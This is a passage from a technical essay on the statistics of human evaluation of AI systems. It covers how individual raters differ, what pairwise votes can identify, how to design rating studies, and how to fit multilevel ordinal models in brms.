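The majority got only one of the 300 articles wrong, even though Expert 3 missed every AI article in the last batch. The experts relied on different clues, so they tended to make different mistakes. Agreement with the majority would have been a good measure of accuracy here, unlike in the example with the confident answers.

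Accuracy also depended on which system had written the articles. On the batch that mixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's articles with human ones, Expert 3 made no mistakes, while Expert 2 missed 20% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones. Expert 2 caught 90% of o1-pro's ordinary articles, but Expert 3 caught only 17% because Expert 3 took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. A single accuracy score for each expert would hide this reversal, much as an aggregate ranking can hide a rater-by-system effect.

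The results don't show how common such skill is. Russell and colleagues wanted to find the upper limit of human ability, so they selected people for accuracy. After one of their first five raters did very well, they recruited ten more people with similar experience. Five of the ten failed a short test on difficult articles, and one of the other five scored below 90% on the first full batch. Frequent use of AI for writing was therefore not enough on its own. The selection partly explains the experts' high scores on the first batch, but not their results on later batches.

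Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, came to the opposite conclusion about individuals, that people were uniformly poor at telling AI from human teammates, with no hidden minority of good detectors. They had 786 people work on tasks in small online groups without telling them that some teammates were AI. Afterwards, participants labelled each of their two teammates as human, AI or unsure. They labelled 31.7% of the AI teammates and 27.6% of the human teammates as AI, which gives a d′ of 0.117. Individual participants' d′ scores had a mean of −0.012 and a standard deviation of 0.697.

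Two judgements per person can't support such a strong conclusion. A person who labels one AI and one human teammate can only have a d′ of about −1.35, 0 or 1.35 after a common correction for very small samples, and guessing alone would produce a spread about as wide as the one observed. The mean is more informative, because it would have been about 0.13 if one person in ten had been a perfect detector and everyone else had guessed, and the 95% confidence interval for the observed mean only goes up to 0.06. The experiment is therefore evidence against a sizeable group of excellent detectors, but it could have missed a few of them, or many people with a slight ability. Participants also had no reason to look for AI. In a small study that Ramos reviewed, people identified their conversation partner with 85% accuracy when they knew it might be a chatbot, and 52% when they didn't.

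Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025), in *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*, collected enough judgements to compare individuals. They showed 250 participants 75 pairs of faces, each for about a second and a half, and asked which face was real. A week later, 100 of them took the test again. Their two scores had a correlation of 0.70, or 0.88 after correction for measurement noise, so some people were reliably better than others. Experience with AI made no difference, unlike in Russell and colleagues' study, but people who were good at telling similar objects apart did somewhat better.

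Chow and colleagues' test doesn't measure how much people differ at detecting typical AI images. It uses faces from an early generator, in pairs chosen to separate good detectors from poor ones, as a test of individual ability should. Chow and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which the average d′ was −0.49, meaning participants judged AI faces to be real more often than real photographs. Individual values ranged from about −2 to 2. A majority vote in such a group would often be wrong, and the best detectors would be among the people who disagreed with it most.

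People chosen for their exceptional memory for faces also do better. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) found that 283 such people outperformed 381 others. In Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery* (2026), Gauthier objects to the common message that nobody can tell AI images from real ones, saying that "what you have is a distribution of people".

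### Disagreement as error or as information

Many evaluators treat disagreement between raters as error to remove. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, had three people score each of 300 items on a five-point scale. Pairs of raters gave the same score only 51% of the time, but *M-GATE* argues that averaging "cancels individual-rater noise". This holds if each item has a true score and the raters' errors are independent. A typical error of 1 point in a single score then falls to about 0.6 in the average of three. But averaging doesn't reduce errors the raters share, and if the raters want different things, the average may not reflect what any of them wants.

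Jiang and colleagues argue that disagreement among raters is information about people. They found that AI judges, including models trained to predict human preferences, matched human ratings less closely on answers that divided the raters, even when overall quality was similar. They blame this on the assumption that everyone shares one idea of quality. Training a system on that assumption does little to encourage answers that a minority would love.

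A split vote doesn't prove that people have different tastes. If 13 of 25 raters prefer one metaphor and 12 prefer the other, there may be two groups with lasting preferences, or all 25 may find the metaphors equally good and choose almost at random. Random choice is especially likely when the answers are of similar quality. In the multilevel model, a lasting preference is part of the rater's own deviation, u, and a random choice is part of the residual, ε. Only the lasting preference describes the rater, and one vote from each rater can't separate the two.

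Disagreement between raters can be informative even when there is a right answer. The majority vote of Russell and colleagues' experts was almost always correct, so someone who only wanted the labels could ignore Expert 3's mistakes, but someone choosing a rater for o1-pro's next articles would need to know about them.

Suppose a fifth of raters reject a confident answer that everyone else likes. If the answer contains a false claim, those raters are right, and the evaluator should correct the majority. If all its claims are true, they may just dislike the tone, and the evaluator has no grounds for calling either group wrong. The votes are the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to check the claims before deciding how to treat the minority.

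## How one average ranking can come from different sets of raters

An evaluator has to find out whether there is a dissenting minority, and how large it is, before deciding how to treat it. The average ranking alone isn't enough to determine this, but with some assumptions about how raters vary, the evaluator can calculate how many raters would rank the outputs differently.

### How many raters hold the opposite order

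Let δ be system A's average lead over system B (the β of the simple multilevel model). A rater prefers B if their own deviation, u_r, is below −δ. Because these deviations are normally distributed with standard deviation τ,

share of raters with a rank reversal = Φ(−δ/τ).

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The share is Φ(−1), or about 16%, if the average gap equals τ, and about 2% if the gap is twice τ.

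The value of τ depends on how raters' opinions of the two systems go together. Let s_A and s_B be the standard deviations, across raters, of their typical scores for A and B, and let ρ be the correlation between those scores. Then

τ² = s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B.

When ρ is high, people who score A higher than the average rater does also tend to score B higher, so the gap between A and B is similar for everyone. If the spreads are equal and ρ is 1, τ is zero and nobody reverses the average ranking.

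In rounded values from the chart-reading experiment, bars and pies have an average gap of 2 points, a spread of 2 points each and a correlation of 0.65. Then τ² is 4 + 4 − 5.2 = 2.8, τ is 1.67, and the share of people whose own ranking reverses the average is Φ(−2/1.67), or about 12%. Stacked bars and bubbles were nearly tied, with a correlation of 0.3. Assuming a gap of 0.3 points and the same spreads, τ is 2.37 and the share is about 45%. Most of the increase comes from the smaller gap, since lowering the correlation alone would only have raised the share from 12% to 20%.

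These figures are approximate, partly because Davis and colleagues estimated the correlations on the logit scale, not in points. But they fit reasonably well with the fuller simulation, in which 20 to 25% of people did best with something other than bars. If each of the three other chart types beats bars for 12% of people, that share should be between 12% and 36%, depending on how much those groups overlap.

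An analyst can also leave out trivial reversals by counting only the raters who prefer B by more than m points. Their share is Φ(−(δ + m)/τ). If m is 1 point, the 12% falls to about 4% and the 45% to about 29%.

Severity doesn't affect any of these shares, because it cancels out of each rater's gap (unless scores are cut off at the bottom of the scale). Differences in severity increase s_A and s_B, but they also raise the correlation, and the two effects cancel. Adding severity with a standard deviation of 3 points to the first example raises each variance from 4 to 13 and the correlation from 0.65 to 0.89, but leaves τ at 1.67. Raters whose average scores are far apart may therefore agree completely about which system is better.

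The formula depends on the normal distribution. Because that distribution is symmetric, the formula can never give a reversal share above 50%, so it implies that most raters side with the average, which real raters may not do. Suppose 70% of raters prefer B by 1 point and 30% prefer A by 5 points. A leads by 0.8 points on average, and the formula gives a reversal share of 39%, but the true share is 70%.

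### Two meanings of a 60% win rate

Pairwise votes contain less information than scores and are easier to misread. Suppose A wins 60% of votes against B. Every rater might prefer A on 60% of prompts, or 60% of raters might always prefer A while the other 40% always prefer B. If each rater votes only once, adding more raters won't help tell these cases apart. Yet in the second case 40% of raters would be better off with B, while in the first no rater consistently prefers B.

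A second vote from each rater is enough to tell the two crowds apart. Suppose each rater judges two prompts drawn at random. In the first crowd, a rater picks A both times with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and B both times with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the rater's two votes agree 52% of the time. In the second crowd, each rater's two votes always agree.

Most real crowds probably lie somewhere in between. Let p_r be the share of prompts on which rater r prefers A, and let v be the variance of p_r across raters. If the average of p_r is 0.6,

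P(a rater's two votes agree) = 0.52 + 2v.

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove a general version of this. They show that persistent disagreement can be measured by taking how often two different raters disagree and subtracting how often one rater's two votes disagree. In the first crowd, both rates are 48%. In the second, different raters disagree 48% of the time, but a rater's own two votes never disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota also prove that any test for telling two such crowds apart using only anonymous single votes must be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

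The variance still doesn't determine how many raters have a reversal. The last three crowds in this table have the same win rate and the same agreement between two votes.

| Crowd | A's win rate | Two votes agree | Three votes all for A | Raters who usually prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 60% of the time | 60% | 52% | 21.6% | 0% |
| 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B | 60% | 100% | 60% | 40% |
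| Half pick A 80% of the time, half 40% | 60% | 60% | 28.8% | 50% |
| 80% pick A 70% of the time, 20% pick A 20% of the time | 60% | 60% | 27.6% | 20% |
| 20% always pick A, 80% choose at random | 60% | 60% | 30% | 0% |

A third vote from each rater would distinguish these three crowds in principle, though the differences are small. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) proves the general rule for coins with unknown biases, which stand in for raters here. With t tosses of each coin, an analyst can learn the first t moments of the distribution of biases (the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵗ, where p is a coin's probability of heads) and nothing more. Two tosses give the mean and variance, and a third adds information about skew.

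Most members of the last crowd in the table have no preference and vote only because they have to. At a 60% win rate, up to 80% of votes could be random, since half of those would go to A and the remaining 20% of voters could all prefer A. Repeated votes don't reveal how common indifference is, but Saravanan and colleagues show that letting raters abstain or declare a tie does.

The two-vote argument also assumes that a rater's votes are independent given their lasting preference. A rater who remembers their first answer may repeat it to be consistent. On a site where people bring their own prompts, someone who only asks about code will keep voting for the better coding system, even if everyone else would do the same on those prompts. Saravanan and colleagues caution that persistent disagreement may come from differences in context or task interpretation as well as values. Their experiments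 used only simulated data, so they don't show how much real raters persistently disagree.

The same ambiguity can affect a whole leaderboard. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two crowds judging six systems, A to F. In the first, 60% of people rank them from A to F and 40% rank them from F to A. The second crowd has ten equal groups, each with a different order, but everyone puts F fourth. In both crowds, 60% of people prefer the alphabetically earlier system in any pair, so a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the systems from A to F both times. The top three, A, B and C, include the favourite of everyone in the second crowd, but they are the three systems that 40% of the first crowd like least.

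Linking two votes from the same person would again help tell the crowds apart. Everyone who prefers F to E in the first crowd also prefers B to A, but only a quarter of those who prefer F to E in the second crowd do. This example assumes that people always vote according to a fixed personal ranking, which real voters don't.

### A winner that nobody ranks first

Suppose half the raters score systems A, B and C as 5, 4 and 1, and the other half score them as 1, 4 and 5. The averages are 3, 4 and 3, so B wins although nobody ranks it first. B may well be the right choice for a company that can offer only one system, because everyone thinks it is good. But a company that could offer two should choose A and C, so that every user could have a system they would score 5.

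Whether B also wins in pairwise votes depends on how consistently raters choose the system they score higher. If they always do, votes split evenly for every pair and the three systems tie. If each rater instead follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with their own scores as the strengths, half of them choose B over A 27% of the time and the other half 95% of the time. B then wins 61% of the votes against A, and the same share against C.

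Votes can also favour the system with the lowest average score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with short, medium and long summaries. A third of people value them at 0, 1 and 4 respectively, another third at 4, 1 and 0, and the last third at 0, 1 and 0. The medium summary averages 1, and the other two average 1.33 each. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the medium summary still wins about 50.3% of the votes against each of the others. A vote records which summary someone prefers but not by how much, so the strong preferences of the first two groups count for little more than the mild preference of the third.

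Shirali and colleagues found something similar in a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car. They used the responses to estimate how strongly each of three political groups favoured each of the four possible answers, then calculated how often each answer would win against a random alternative. The answer with the highest overall win rate was the second or third choice of every group.

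They also found that showing some options more often than others could change the order in 306 of 1,519 survey questions, and the first place in 136. These results come from estimated preferences of groups, not from real pairwise votes, but the same problem can affect leaderboards, because adding several similar systems changes which opponents the others face. If all raters shared one set of Bradley-Terry strengths, the mix of opponents would not affect the order, given enough votes.

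### What sparse votes can identify

Shirali and colleagues prove that even an unlimited number of anonymous single votes would not determine how systems rank by people's average scores. They also show that a broad class of estimation methods can't recover how much people's gaps vary from such votes. Pairs of votes known to come from the same person are enough to estimate that variation.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that one vote per person is enough to find the option with the highest average score, but not to measure the spread. They also prove that two votes per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences. These results appear to contradict those of Shirali and colleagues and Tian and colleagues because the papers make different assumptions.

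In Ge and colleagues' model, each answer has a list of numerical features, such as length or formality, and a person's score for it is a weighted sum of them. They put everyone's weights on a common scale, which rules out a group whose preferences are stronger overall than the others'. They also assume that the researcher can find two answers that differ in any chosen combination of features. Two votes on many different pairs then reveal much more than two votes on the same pair. Comparisons on a leaderboard are more limited, because the set of systems is fixed and users often choose the prompts.

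Asking each person to choose among three answers instead of two can also reveal more about their preferences. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) consider a crowd split into two equal halves with exactly opposite tastes. Every pair of answers then splits 50–50, as it would if nobody had a preference. Suppose one half values three answers at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half values them at −2, 0 and 2. If people choose one of the three under the natural extension of the Bradley-Terry formula, they pick the second answer 12% of the time, compared with 33% for an indifferent crowd.

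Chidambaram and colleagues draw on an earlier result from econometrics to show that the full distribution of tastes can be identified when each person makes just one choice among three answers. Scores must be weighted sums of features, and the answers people see must vary widely and not depend on their tastes. In practice the benefit may be modest. In a simulation with two opposite personality types and a third type, their method predicted the opposite types' choices with 52% and 55% accuracy from choices between two answers, and 58% for both from choices among three. Systems trained with the types already known reached 76% and 77%.

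Single pairwise votes can be enough to identify different types of rater in a simple crowd. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove that if raters form exactly two types, each with its own Bradley-Terry strengths, and there are at least five systems, the win rates almost always determine both sets of strengths and the share of raters in each type. The exceptions include the crowd with exactly opposite tastes. Counting the unknowns suggests why five systems are needed, since n systems give n(n − 1)/2 win rates and 2n − 1 unknowns. Four systems therefore give 6 win rates for 7 unknowns, while five give 10 for 9.

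This result is hard to use on real votes because it assumes unlimited data and an analyst who already knows that there are two types. With more types, even complete rankings from every rater may not be enough to identify the mixture. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) reports that, under the standard extension of Bradley-Terry, mixtures of types are not identifiable from full rankings of n systems when there are (n + 1)/2 or more types, which is three or more for five systems.

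These methods estimate the distribution of tastes in the crowd, not the taste of a particular person. Chidambaram and colleagues show that an analyst can estimate one person's taste from enough varied pairwise votes by that person, but more votes are needed when more features affect the person's choices.

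## Collecting judgements that can show individual differences

To describe an individual rater, an evaluator needs many judgements from that person that can be compared with other people's. The evaluator has to plan for this before collecting judgements, because later analysis cannot recover which ones came from the same person if nobody recorded it.

### Identifying each rater

The easiest requirement to meet is a persistent identifier, a code stored with each of a rater's judgements that stays the same across sessions. Without it, the evaluator has only anonymous votes and can't tell whether the same people keep dissenting. An identifier that changes with every visit is only slightly better. Someone who casts 60 votes over 20 visits then looks like 20 people with three votes each, and partial pooling pulls all 20 estimates towards the average.

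Ignoring who made each judgement also makes the aggregate ranking look more certain than it is. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) collected ratings of machine-written summaries from 60 people per task and used them to simulate studies in which all the systems were equally good on average. Like the real raters, the simulated ones differed in severity and in which systems they favoured. When three raters judged every summary, standard tests that ignored rater identity gave false positives in about 40% of the studies, instead of the intended 5%. Steen and Markert also surveyed 95 published evaluations of summaries, of which only 26 fully described how the judgements were divided among raters.

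Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured a similar effect using three sets of human labels. In the first, DICES, 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The second contains 107,620 social media comments labelled for toxicity, and the third, D3code, has 4,554 items that people from 21 countries labelled for offensiveness. The researchers simulated studies by sampling these labels with replacement. Each study compared a system A, whose labels were drawn afresh from the human ones, with a system B, some of whose labels were randomly altered (30% in the main results). A sound test should show that A matches people better.

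They drew the raters in three ways:

- The first scheme picks a group of raters and uses the same group for every item, so a strict rater is strict throughout.
- The second picks raters separately for each item, which breaks the link between one person's judgements.
- The third picks batches of items and then draws raters from the people who judged each batch, as is common in crowdsourcing.

On DICES, with 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value was 0.045 when the same raters were kept across items and 0.019 when they weren't. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the systems don't differ, so not keeping the same raters made the evidence look stronger than it was. When only 20% of B's labels were altered, the p-value for accuracy reached the usual 0.05 threshold with 25,000 ratings under the second scheme, but not even with 50,000 under the first.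 On the toxicity data, the third scheme required two to five times as many ratings as the second, depending on the measure. D3code was tested only under the second scheme, so it can't be used to compare schemes.

These experiments use safety and toxicity labels, not preferences between real systems, and they test only the average difference. They still show that an evaluator needs rater identifiers even to report an average honestly. Pandita and colleagues had few datasets to choose from because public ones often omit them.

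### Shared prompts

In a crossed design, every rater judges the same items from the same systems, as in DICES. To see what this gains, split the residual ε of the multilevel model into two parts. One part is the effect of the prompt on the gap between A and B for everyone, with variance σ_p². The other is everything else, with variance σ_e². If two raters each judge N prompts, the noise variance of the difference between their average gaps is

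2σ_e²/N with the same prompts, and

2(σ_p² + σ_e²)/N with different prompts.

When two raters judge the same prompts, the prompt effects cancel out of the difference between their averages. In the earlier example σ² was 4. If half of that comes from the prompts and N is 100, the standard error of the difference is 0.20 points with shared prompts and 0.28 with different ones. Each rater would need 200 different prompts to match the precision of 100 shared ones. If no two raters share a prompt, the evaluator can't tell whether an unusual judgement reflects the rater or the prompt.

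Shared prompts make the average less precise, however, because the study covers fewer prompts in total. Let R be the number of raters. The variance of the estimated average gap is

τ²/R + σ_p²/N + σ_e²/(RN) with shared prompts, and

τ²/R + (σ_p² + σ_e²)/(RN) with different prompts.

With τ = 0.5 and 20 raters judging 100 prompts each, the standard error is 0.18 if the raters share prompts and 0.12 if each has separate ones. Steen and Markert therefore recommend giving each rater separate documents, and their simulations confirmed that this detects differences between systems more often for the same number of judgements. Their advice is right for a study that only needs the average, but using separate documents makes individual raters harder to compare. A study with both aims can give all raters a common set of prompts, plus some for each rater that no one else sees.

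### Repeated items

Even when raters share prompts, a single judgement of each item can't show whether a rater is consistent. A rater who usually prefers A but chooses B on one prompt may have a stable reason or may have chosen almost at random. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of AI judges, makes the same point about scores. It uses three runs per item because one run can't separate noise from a judge's stable reaction to a particular answer. Repeats aren't necessary for estimating a rater's overall preference between two systems, since judgements on different prompts are enough for that.

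The few available repeat comparisons suggest that preferences are fairly unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. If people have a usual choice for each pair and make it with the same probability each time, that probability is about 80%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The margin of error on the 68% is at least 10 percentage points, and seven or eight repeats per person are too few to tell which of the ten were inconsistent.

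The study tested its models only on pairs with a strong preference, because agreement was low when people had called one answer only slightly better. That gives cleaner data, but it would be a poor choice for finding individual differences, because a rater can have mild but lasting preferences.

Repeats work best after a delay, so that raters don't remember their earlier choices, and with the two answers in reverse order. Someone who always picks the answer on the left looks consistent if the order stays the same, but contradicts themselves every time it is reversed. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used both precautions when it asked people to rate how similar two answers were. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 repeats for overall similarity and 19 of 24 for similarity of meaning.

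### Judgements per rater

If a rater judges n prompts and picks A on some share of them, the standard error of that share is at most

√(0.25/n).

A single vote has a variance of 0.25 when both choices are equally likely, and 0.24 when the rater picks A 40% or 60% of the time. For example, a rater might pick A 40% of the time in a crowd whose average is 60%.

| Judgements by the rater | Standard error | Distance from the 60% average | Distance from an even split |
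|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 points | 2 standard errors | 1 standard error |
| 100 | 5 points | 4 standard errors | 2 standard errors |
| 300 | 2.9 points | 6.9 standard errors | 3.5 standard errors |

With 25 judgements, the rater only just stands out from the average. Among 100 raters who really prefer A 60% of the time, about three would pick it 10 times or fewer out of 25 by chance. With 100 judgements each, a rate of 40% or lower would almost never happen by chance.

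A rank reversal is harder to establish than a departure from the average, because the rater's true share of judgements favouring A must be below 50%, not just below the 60% average. A rater who picks A 40% of the time is only one standard error from an even split after 25 judgements and two after 100. An evaluator looking for individual reversals of this size should therefore plan for a few hundred judgements per rater.

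These figures apply to a single pair of systems, with a new prompt for each judgement. Ten systems form 45 pairs, so 300 judgements spread evenly would give fewer than seven per pair. A Bradley-Terry model can combine information across pairs, but researchers studying individuals will still learn more by comparing three or four systems than by comparing 50.

### Raters per item and the total budget

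Collecting more judgements from each rater usually means recruiting fewer raters. The table below shows four ways to divide 600 judgements, with τ = 0.5 and σ = 2 as before and different prompts for each rater. The standard error of the average gap is √(τ²/R + σ²/600). For one rater's gap, before partial pooling, it is σ/√n.

| Raters | Judgements each | Standard error of the average gap | Standard error of one rater's gap |
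|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 30 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 600 | 1 | 0.08 | 2.00 |

The design that estimates the average most precisely is the worst for learning about individual raters. Three raters can't provide a precise average. Its standard error would be 0.29 even if each rater made unlimited judgements, because the term τ²/R shrinks only when more raters are added.

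In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated the emojis that several AI systems had chosen for 290 sentences. Differences in the raters' overall severity accounted for 22.1% of the variation in scores, while differences between systems accounted for only 0.7%. Claude 3 Haiku ranked first when one rater was left out and last when another was. The study estimated that a reliable ranking would require 27 raters for the same number of sentences.

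A small panel may also miss a minority. If one person in 20 has an unusual preference, a panel of ten randomly chosen raters has a 40% chance of including at least one such person, and a panel of 60 has a 95% chance.

Studies of how many raters should judge each item seem to contradict one another. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) had professional translators mark errors in machine translations, and found that rating n documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice each. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) had crowdworkers check explanations of what parts of a neural network respond to, and found that one or two raters per input were best for most budgets. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) concluded that even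 five to ten ratings per item are often too few, and that as many as 100 can be worthwhile.

The studies disagree mostly because they measure different things. An average over items improves with more items, because each new item adds information about the systems. A measure that compares the spread of human answers to each item needs many answers per item to estimate that spread. In simulations for *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), the accuracy metric worked best on DICES-like data with a single rating for each of 1,000 items. A measure of the full distribution needed only 500 ratings in total, but worked best with 80 per item. At 80 each, 500 ratings cover about six conversations, which would be far too few to represent what people ask chatbots.

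Both simulation studies treat ratings of different items as independent, so the number of raters they recommend could be met with different people for every item. Ratings collected that way can show how divided people are about an answer, but not whether the same people dissent each time. When Pandita and colleagues later kept the same raters across items, the best number of raters per item on DICES rose from 40 to 100 for one of the distribution measures, and 100 was the most they tried.

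Adding raters can also make a ranking worse if the method estimates something about each rater. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) found that this could happen when a small total number of comparisons was spread over more judges, because the estimates for each judge became too noisy. More judges helped when there were plenty of comparisons.

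### Balanced assignment

An evaluator must also decide which rater sees which system. Consider two equally good systems and two raters who each score 100 answers. The lenient rater gives every answer 5 and the harsh one gives every answer 4. The harsh rater happens to see system A 80% of the time, and the lenient rater sees system B 80% of the time. The averages are then

A: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.2

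B: 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.8

B appears 0.6 points better than A, although neither rater scored it higher. More answers in the same proportions would only make this false gap look more certain.

A common remedy is to subtract each rater's own average from their scores. This works here only because the systems are equal. If A were 1 point better, its higher scores would raise the harsh rater's average, because that rater saw so much of A. Subtracting that average would then remove some of A's lead, and the measured gap would be 0.64 points. A regression that estimates rater and system effects together would recover the full point, because each rater saw both systems. If the harsh rater had seen only A and the lenient one only B, no method could separate severity from quality, and we couldn't measure either rater's preference between the systems.

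It is safest to have each rater judge every system's answer to the same prompt. Riley and colleagues tested this by drawing many simulated studies from their translation ratings. They counted a pair of studies as stable if every significant difference in the first had the same direction in the second. Giving one rater all the translations of a document roughly doubled the share of stable pairs for English to German, compared with unrestricted assignment. Giving each rater equal numbers of translations from every system, but from different documents, helped less. A rater may be stricter about some kinds of text than others, and only a shared document removes that difference from the comparison.

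Many crowdsourcing platforms let people do as many tasks as they like, so a few fast workers can dominate the average while most people do too few for anyone to estimate their preferences. Riley and colleagues recommend equal workloads, although in their data these made rankings more stable for English to German translation but less stable for English to Chinese. The researchers attribute the Chinese result to noisier judgements of individual documents. The case for equal workloads is stronger when studying individuals, because every rater's estimate then has similar precision.

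### Prompts that raters write themselves

On Arena and similar sites, raters write their own prompts. This makes the votes realistic, since people ask about things they care about and often know enough to judge the answer. But each rater then judges answers to a separate set of prompts, so differences between raters' votes can reflect their topics as well as their tastes.

For example, suppose everyone has the same taste and prefers system A to system B on 70% of coding prompts and 40% of other prompts. A programmer whose prompts are 90% code will pick A 67% of the time, while a novelist whose prompts are 10% code will pick A 43% of the time. They appear to rank the systems in opposite orders, but they would agree as often as anyone else if they saw the same prompts. Collecting more votes from each of them would make the apparent disagreement more convincing, because the mix of prompts would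 stay the same.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the study. Someone choosing a system for the programmer can use the 67% directly, because the programmer will keep asking about code. But the figure would mislead someone training a system to suit different tastes, because these two users need a system that is good at both kinds of task.

Comparing raters within topics removes part of the problem, but two people's coding prompts can still differ in difficulty, length or language. A better solution is to ask every rater to judge a common set of prompts as well as their own. Building the common set from prompts the raters submitted keeps it realistic. If the programmer and the novelist agree on the common set but not on their own prompts, the difference probably comes from their prompts.

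### Screening out careless raters

Some raters click at random, and keeping them adds noise to every estimate. But screening out raters who disagree with the others can also remove people who paid attention and held an unusual view.

The researchers who analysed DICES may have removed some raters whose unusual judgements were honest. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) combined DICES with a related set of conversations and excluded 31 raters, leaving 252. They first flagged people who disagreed with others unusually often, frequently gave the same response, or took an unusually short or long time. They then checked the flagged raters' answers by hand and removed those who still looked suspicious. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) mention only speed and identical answers as examples of the criteria. Neither paper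 reports how many raters were flagged for disagreement. The manual check offers some protection, but a person who honestly thinks nearly everything is safe can look much like someone who isn't reading.

Even modest screening of this kind can change the result. If raters' deviations are normally distributed and an evaluator removes the 10% of raters furthest from the average, the standard deviation among the rest falls by about a fifth. When the average gap equals τ, the share of raters with a rank reversal falls from 16% to 12%. Measured agreement would then be higher partly because the evaluator had removed people who disagreed.

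Checks with known answers avoid this as long as the answers don't depend on taste. Davis and colleagues excluded participants who were wrong by more than 50 percentage points on over a quarter of the trials at either of two very easy proportions. Participants who read pie charts more accurately than bars, or had any other unusual order of accuracy across chart types, could still pass. The researchers released the data with and without the exclusions so that others could check whether the rule affected the results.

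Evaluators of AI outputs can use similar checks. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* included some pairs of identical answers, which should get the highest similarity score of 5. Raters gave them a 5 in 46 of 48 cases and never less than 4. In a preference study, the check could pair a sensible answer with an answer to a completely different question. A subtle factual error would be a poor check, because a careful rater might notice it and still prefer that answer for its style.

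Low consistency isn't a safe reason to exclude a rater either. A rater who reverses half of their choices on repeated pairs may be careless, or may find the answers equally good. Including some pairs with an obvious difference in quality helps distinguish the two cases, because only a careful rater will be consistent on those pairs.

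## Choosing and fitting the multilevel model

Scores need an ordinal model, votes need a Bradley-Terry model, and right-or-wrong judgements need a logistic model. Each model can include a deviation for every rater on every system, which allows raters to rank the systems differently.

### Scores on a scale

Raters rarely use a scale evenly. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed scores that 15 trained raters had given to news summaries on seven-point scales. Most seldom used the low end and often gave a 7. A rater who gives nearly everything a 7 has little room to show a preference, so a small gap between that rater's scores may reflect as strong an opinion as a large gap between someone else's.

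An ordinal model deals with this by assuming that each rater has an underlying opinion, η, with no upper limit. Thresholds divide the range of opinions into scores:

P(score > k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_r(η − κ_k)))

η = β_s − λ_r + u_rs + h_i + g_is

Here η is rater r's opinion of system s's answer to prompt i, κ_k is the threshold between scores k and k + 1, and α_r is the rater's consistency. If η is 1 unit above the threshold between 5 and 6, a rater with a consistency of 0.3 gives a 6 or 7 about 57% of the time, compared with about 73% for a consistency of 1 and 88% for a consistency of 2.

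An analyst can fit this model with brms, the package for the statistical language R that Davis and colleagues used:

```r
brm(
  bf(score ~ system + (1 | rater) + (1 | rater:system) +
       (1 | prompt) + (1 | prompt:system),
     disc ~ 0 + (1 | rater)),
  family = cumulative("logit"),
  prior = c(prior(normal(0, 1), class = b),
            prior(normal(0, 0.5), class = sd),
            prior(normal(0, 0.3), class = sd, dpar = disc)),
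  data = ratings
)
```

The terms in the code correspond to the symbols in the equation:

- `system` estimates β_s, the average rater's opinion of each system, relative to a reference system.
- `(1 | rater)` shifts all of one rater's opinions up or down. The shift equals −λ_r, where λ_r is the rater's severity.
- `(1 | rater:system)` estimates u_rs, the rater-by-system effect.
- `(1 | prompt)` estimates h_i, which is high for prompts that every system answers well.
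- `(1 | prompt:system)` estimates g_is, which covers one system's unusually good or bad answer to one prompt. Without it, a rater who happened to see a system's worst answers could appear to dislike the system.
- `disc ~ 0 + (1 | rater)` estimates the logarithm of α_r. The zero fixes a typical rater's consistency at 1, because doubling every α_r and halving every other quantity would leave the probabilities unchanged.

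The deviations in each bracketed term follow a normal distribution, and estimating its spread from the data produces the partial pooling. Rater r prefers A to B when β_A + u_rA is greater than β_B + u_rB. The rater's severity and consistency don't affect this preference.

If no rater judged the same answer twice, a low α_r can mean either that a rater is inconsistent or that they have stable but unusual reactions to particular answers. If raters judged some answers more than once, the analyst can add `(1 | rater:prompt:system)` to capture those reactions, and α_r then comes closer to measuring only how consistently a rater judges the same answer.

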